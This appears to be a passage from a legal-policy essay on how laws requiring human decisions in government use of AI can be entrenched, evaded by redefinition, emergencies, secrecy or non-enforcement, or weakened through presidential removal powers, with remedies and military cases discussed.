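Every legislature has the same lawmaking power as the one before it, so it can repeal an earlier statute, including any clause that forbids repeal. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1810 that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." If it could, a majority could go on governing voters who had never elected it.

Congress can at least make a repeal conspicuous. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules and hold hearings, provides that a later statute displaces its procedures only if it does so expressly. Courts treat this provision as a guide to what Congress meant in the later statute, and a later Congress can always displace the procedures explicitly.

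Entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law, has to come from something other than an ordinary statute, and constitutional text is its strongest source. A US president who wanted fewer criminal juries would need a constitutional amendment, and the last one was ratified in 1992. In England, where the right to a jury rests on ordinary law, the government proposed in December 2025 that judges sit alone in many cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less.

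Some state constitutions give laws passed by ballot initiative more protection than ordinary statutes but less than constitutional provisions. Arizona's constitution bars the legislature from repealing these laws and allows it to amend them only by a three-quarters vote and only to further the law's purpose. An initiative requiring a human to approve every termination of state benefits would be hard to remove in Arizona.

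Conditions on federal funding can also make a rule durable. The federal food stamp law requires states that want its funding to use civil servants hired on merit to certify households for benefits. Congress can change that condition by statute, but a governor or state legislature cannot. Restrictions in annual spending laws are less durable because they lapse unless Congress renews them.

Treaties bind a country only as long as it stays in them. Britain could not lawfully have dropped Article 22 while it belonged to the EU, and France and Germany cannot do so alone today. A treaty gives less protection in the United States, where a later statute overrides it in domestic courts.

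### Avoiding a rule without repealing it

The easiest way to weaken a human-decision requirement is to change how its terms are defined. The British law of 2025 lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as "meaningful human involvement," so a future government could declare a quick check sufficient without asking Parliament to amend the statute. The IRS used similar discretion when it defined which tax penalties need no supervisor's approval.

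Emergencies provide another way around human-decision requirements. Rozenshtein notes that the United States has more than 40 national emergencies in force and that courts usually defer to presidents who invoke them. He expects AI-enabled attacks to make emergencies close to permanent. In his scenario, a cyberattack lasts two days, but the automated surveillance set up in response never ends. Emergency exceptions can be narrower. Under the federal wiretap law, specially designated officers may start listening in an emergency before a judge approves, but must apply for an order within 48 hours.

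Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a breach. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its safeguards. Rozenshtein borrows the law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, used inside programs that outsiders cannot see.

A government can also fail to enforce its own rules. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Agencies often neglect their duties even without such a decision. Langevin cites 2023 research in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by key federal AI policies.

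Some breaches leave nobody able to sue. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Someone whose benefits have stopped can usually show such an injury. But if prosecutors let software discard cases in bulk, the suspects would benefit and the victims would lack standing. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a mother could not sue to make Texas prosecute her child's father for not paying support, because a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else. An official whose approval the agency skipped would probably lack standing too, unless the agency also punished that official.

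### Replacing the person

A president who cannot abolish a requirement for an officer's approval may still be able to dismiss the officer. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court made such dismissals easier on June 29, 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute let presidents remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court held, six to three, that this limit violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that all executive power belongs to the President, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officers who use it.

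The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed such limits since 1935. The President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history.

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Such rules would survive a purge better than job protection does. A president can fire a commissioner who votes no, but the commission would still lack the vote it needs. A replacement generally needs Senate confirmation, and until then the commission might be unable to act. This suits people who fear what an agency might do, but not those who rely on it for protection.

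The Court left open whether Congress may still protect inferior officers, which could affect the administrative law judges who hear disability appeals. It also did not settle the position of ordinary civil servants. President Trump created a category called Schedule F for career staff with influence over policy in a 2020 order, and President Biden revoked it in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). In February 2026, without waiting for the Court to settle the matter, the administration restored the category as Schedule Policy/Career through an OPM rule.

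On June 3, Trump moved close to 8,000 federal employees into at-will status (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). Agencies had one week to carry out the change (Wagner, 2026, *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). These employees lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal afterwards. Retaliating against whistleblowers is still banned, but the employing agency will enforce the ban instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). An employee who refuses an illegal order must therefore seek protection from the agency that gave it. Protect Democracy argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on June 24, that the change strips career staff of protections that Congress required.

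Eight thousand people are a small part of a civilian workforce of more than two million. A broader threat comes from dismissals that bypass civil service law by relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, as with the prosecutor Maurene Comey. CBS News reported that Judge Furman let her case proceed in court, rather than before the administrative board that normally hears such disputes, because the government relied only on the Constitution. He later ruled the firing unlawful. Lawfare describes a similar ruling by Judge Nachmanoff, who asked whether a limit on removing an inferior officer impeded the President's constitutional duty and answered "a clear 'no.'"

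Higher courts may disagree. The federal appeals court that handles most civil service cases agreed to have all its judges hear a dispute over these firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's lawsuit proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

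In *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, Rosenblum and Hills (2026) suggest that courts could let the President control officials to carry out policy goals, while allowing the law to limit the President to supervision where good administration requires it. Deciding whether a particular claimant is disabled seems administrative, while choosing how many claims to review seems to be a policy decision. Prosecutors are harder to classify because their individual decisions can be both.

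### Military force

Rules on human control of weapons are among the weakest, although lives are at stake. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own, and a senior official can waive its special review of new weapons in cases of urgent military need.

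Congress declared in the defense law for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A president cannot withdraw this declaration because it is part of a statute, but it is a statement of policy with no penalty and no obvious way to challenge a breach in court.

An international understanding can be weaker still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks recorded this. China's account said only that AI should stay under human control. Without a text, the governments could disagree about whether a person must approve each target or only switch the system on, and neither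 could show that the other had broken the agreement.

### Canceling the act or instructing the official

The rules that have lasted best are those that cancel a government act if the right person did not perform it. Under the 1968 wiretap law, for example, prosecutors have known since *Giordano* that they may lose their recordings if the wrong official approves the application, and defense lawyers have good reason to check. When the short list of officials proved inconvenient, Congress lengthened it by statute, and it now includes certain deputy assistant attorneys general. Lower-ranking officials can therefore make the decision, but the law has required a human to make it for more than half a century.

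The OMB memoranda only instruct officials. An agency that skips a required human review risks criticism from OMB, which answers to the same president. The agency's decision still stands, so nobody outside the government gains anything by proving a breach.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the remedy, because wiretap rules protect criminal defendants, who usually have lawyers and a great deal to lose. Canceling government acts also provokes resistance. Parliament had little reason to reverse the law on ministers' detention decisions until the Adams judgment threatened to cost money. Judges may hesitate to cancel a million decisions.

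A legislature could reduce both problems by limiting the remedy to the person affected. If an agency ended a benefit without the required human decision, payments would continue until an official had decided the case properly, and the agency would have to prove that the official had done so. The cost would grow with the number of breaches, and a court would not have to choose between canceling all the agency's decisions and excusing all its breaches.

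### Rozenshtein's doubts about legislation

Rozenshtein considers a statute requiring a "human-in-the-loop" for critical decisions and doubts that it would work. A president can veto limits on presidential power, and Rozenshtein finds it hard to imagine a majority large enough to override the veto. The executive could also interpret the law narrowly, ignore it or hide its systems by classifying them, and human approval could become a formality.

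Congress can sometimes avoid or override a veto. It can attach a requirement to a bill that a president needs, as it did with the nuclear statement. It can also override a veto when enough members badly want the rest of the bill, as it did on January 1, 2021, after President Trump vetoed the annual defense bill. States can legislate for their own courts and agencies without a president's approval, as Virginia has.

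Narrow interpretation by agencies has been less of a danger since a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Federal courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous. This helps only if somebody can sue, so the law should give affected people an express right to do so.

The law can require human decisions even when the proceedings are secret. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the Attorney General or another top Justice Department official must approve applications for national security wiretaps, and judges of a special court consider them in secret. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, even though several senior officials had signed them. But the signed applications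 also gave the inspector general a record to investigate, and an automated system with no such procedure might leave much less.

Of the concerns about human-decision requirements, rubber-stamping is the one that legislation addresses least well. A statute can limit caseloads, require agencies to plant errors to test reviewers, and protect reviewers who disagree. But all of these measures cost agencies money, and a later Congress can cut the budget without changing the requirement.

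Rozenshtein's deeper remedy was for judges and scholars to reconsider the theory that the President must control the whole executive branch. Eight months after his lecture, *Slaughter* moved the law closer to that theory. A statute can still require an official to decide, but for now its value as a check depends partly on how courts answer the questions *Slaughter* left open about who may fire that official.
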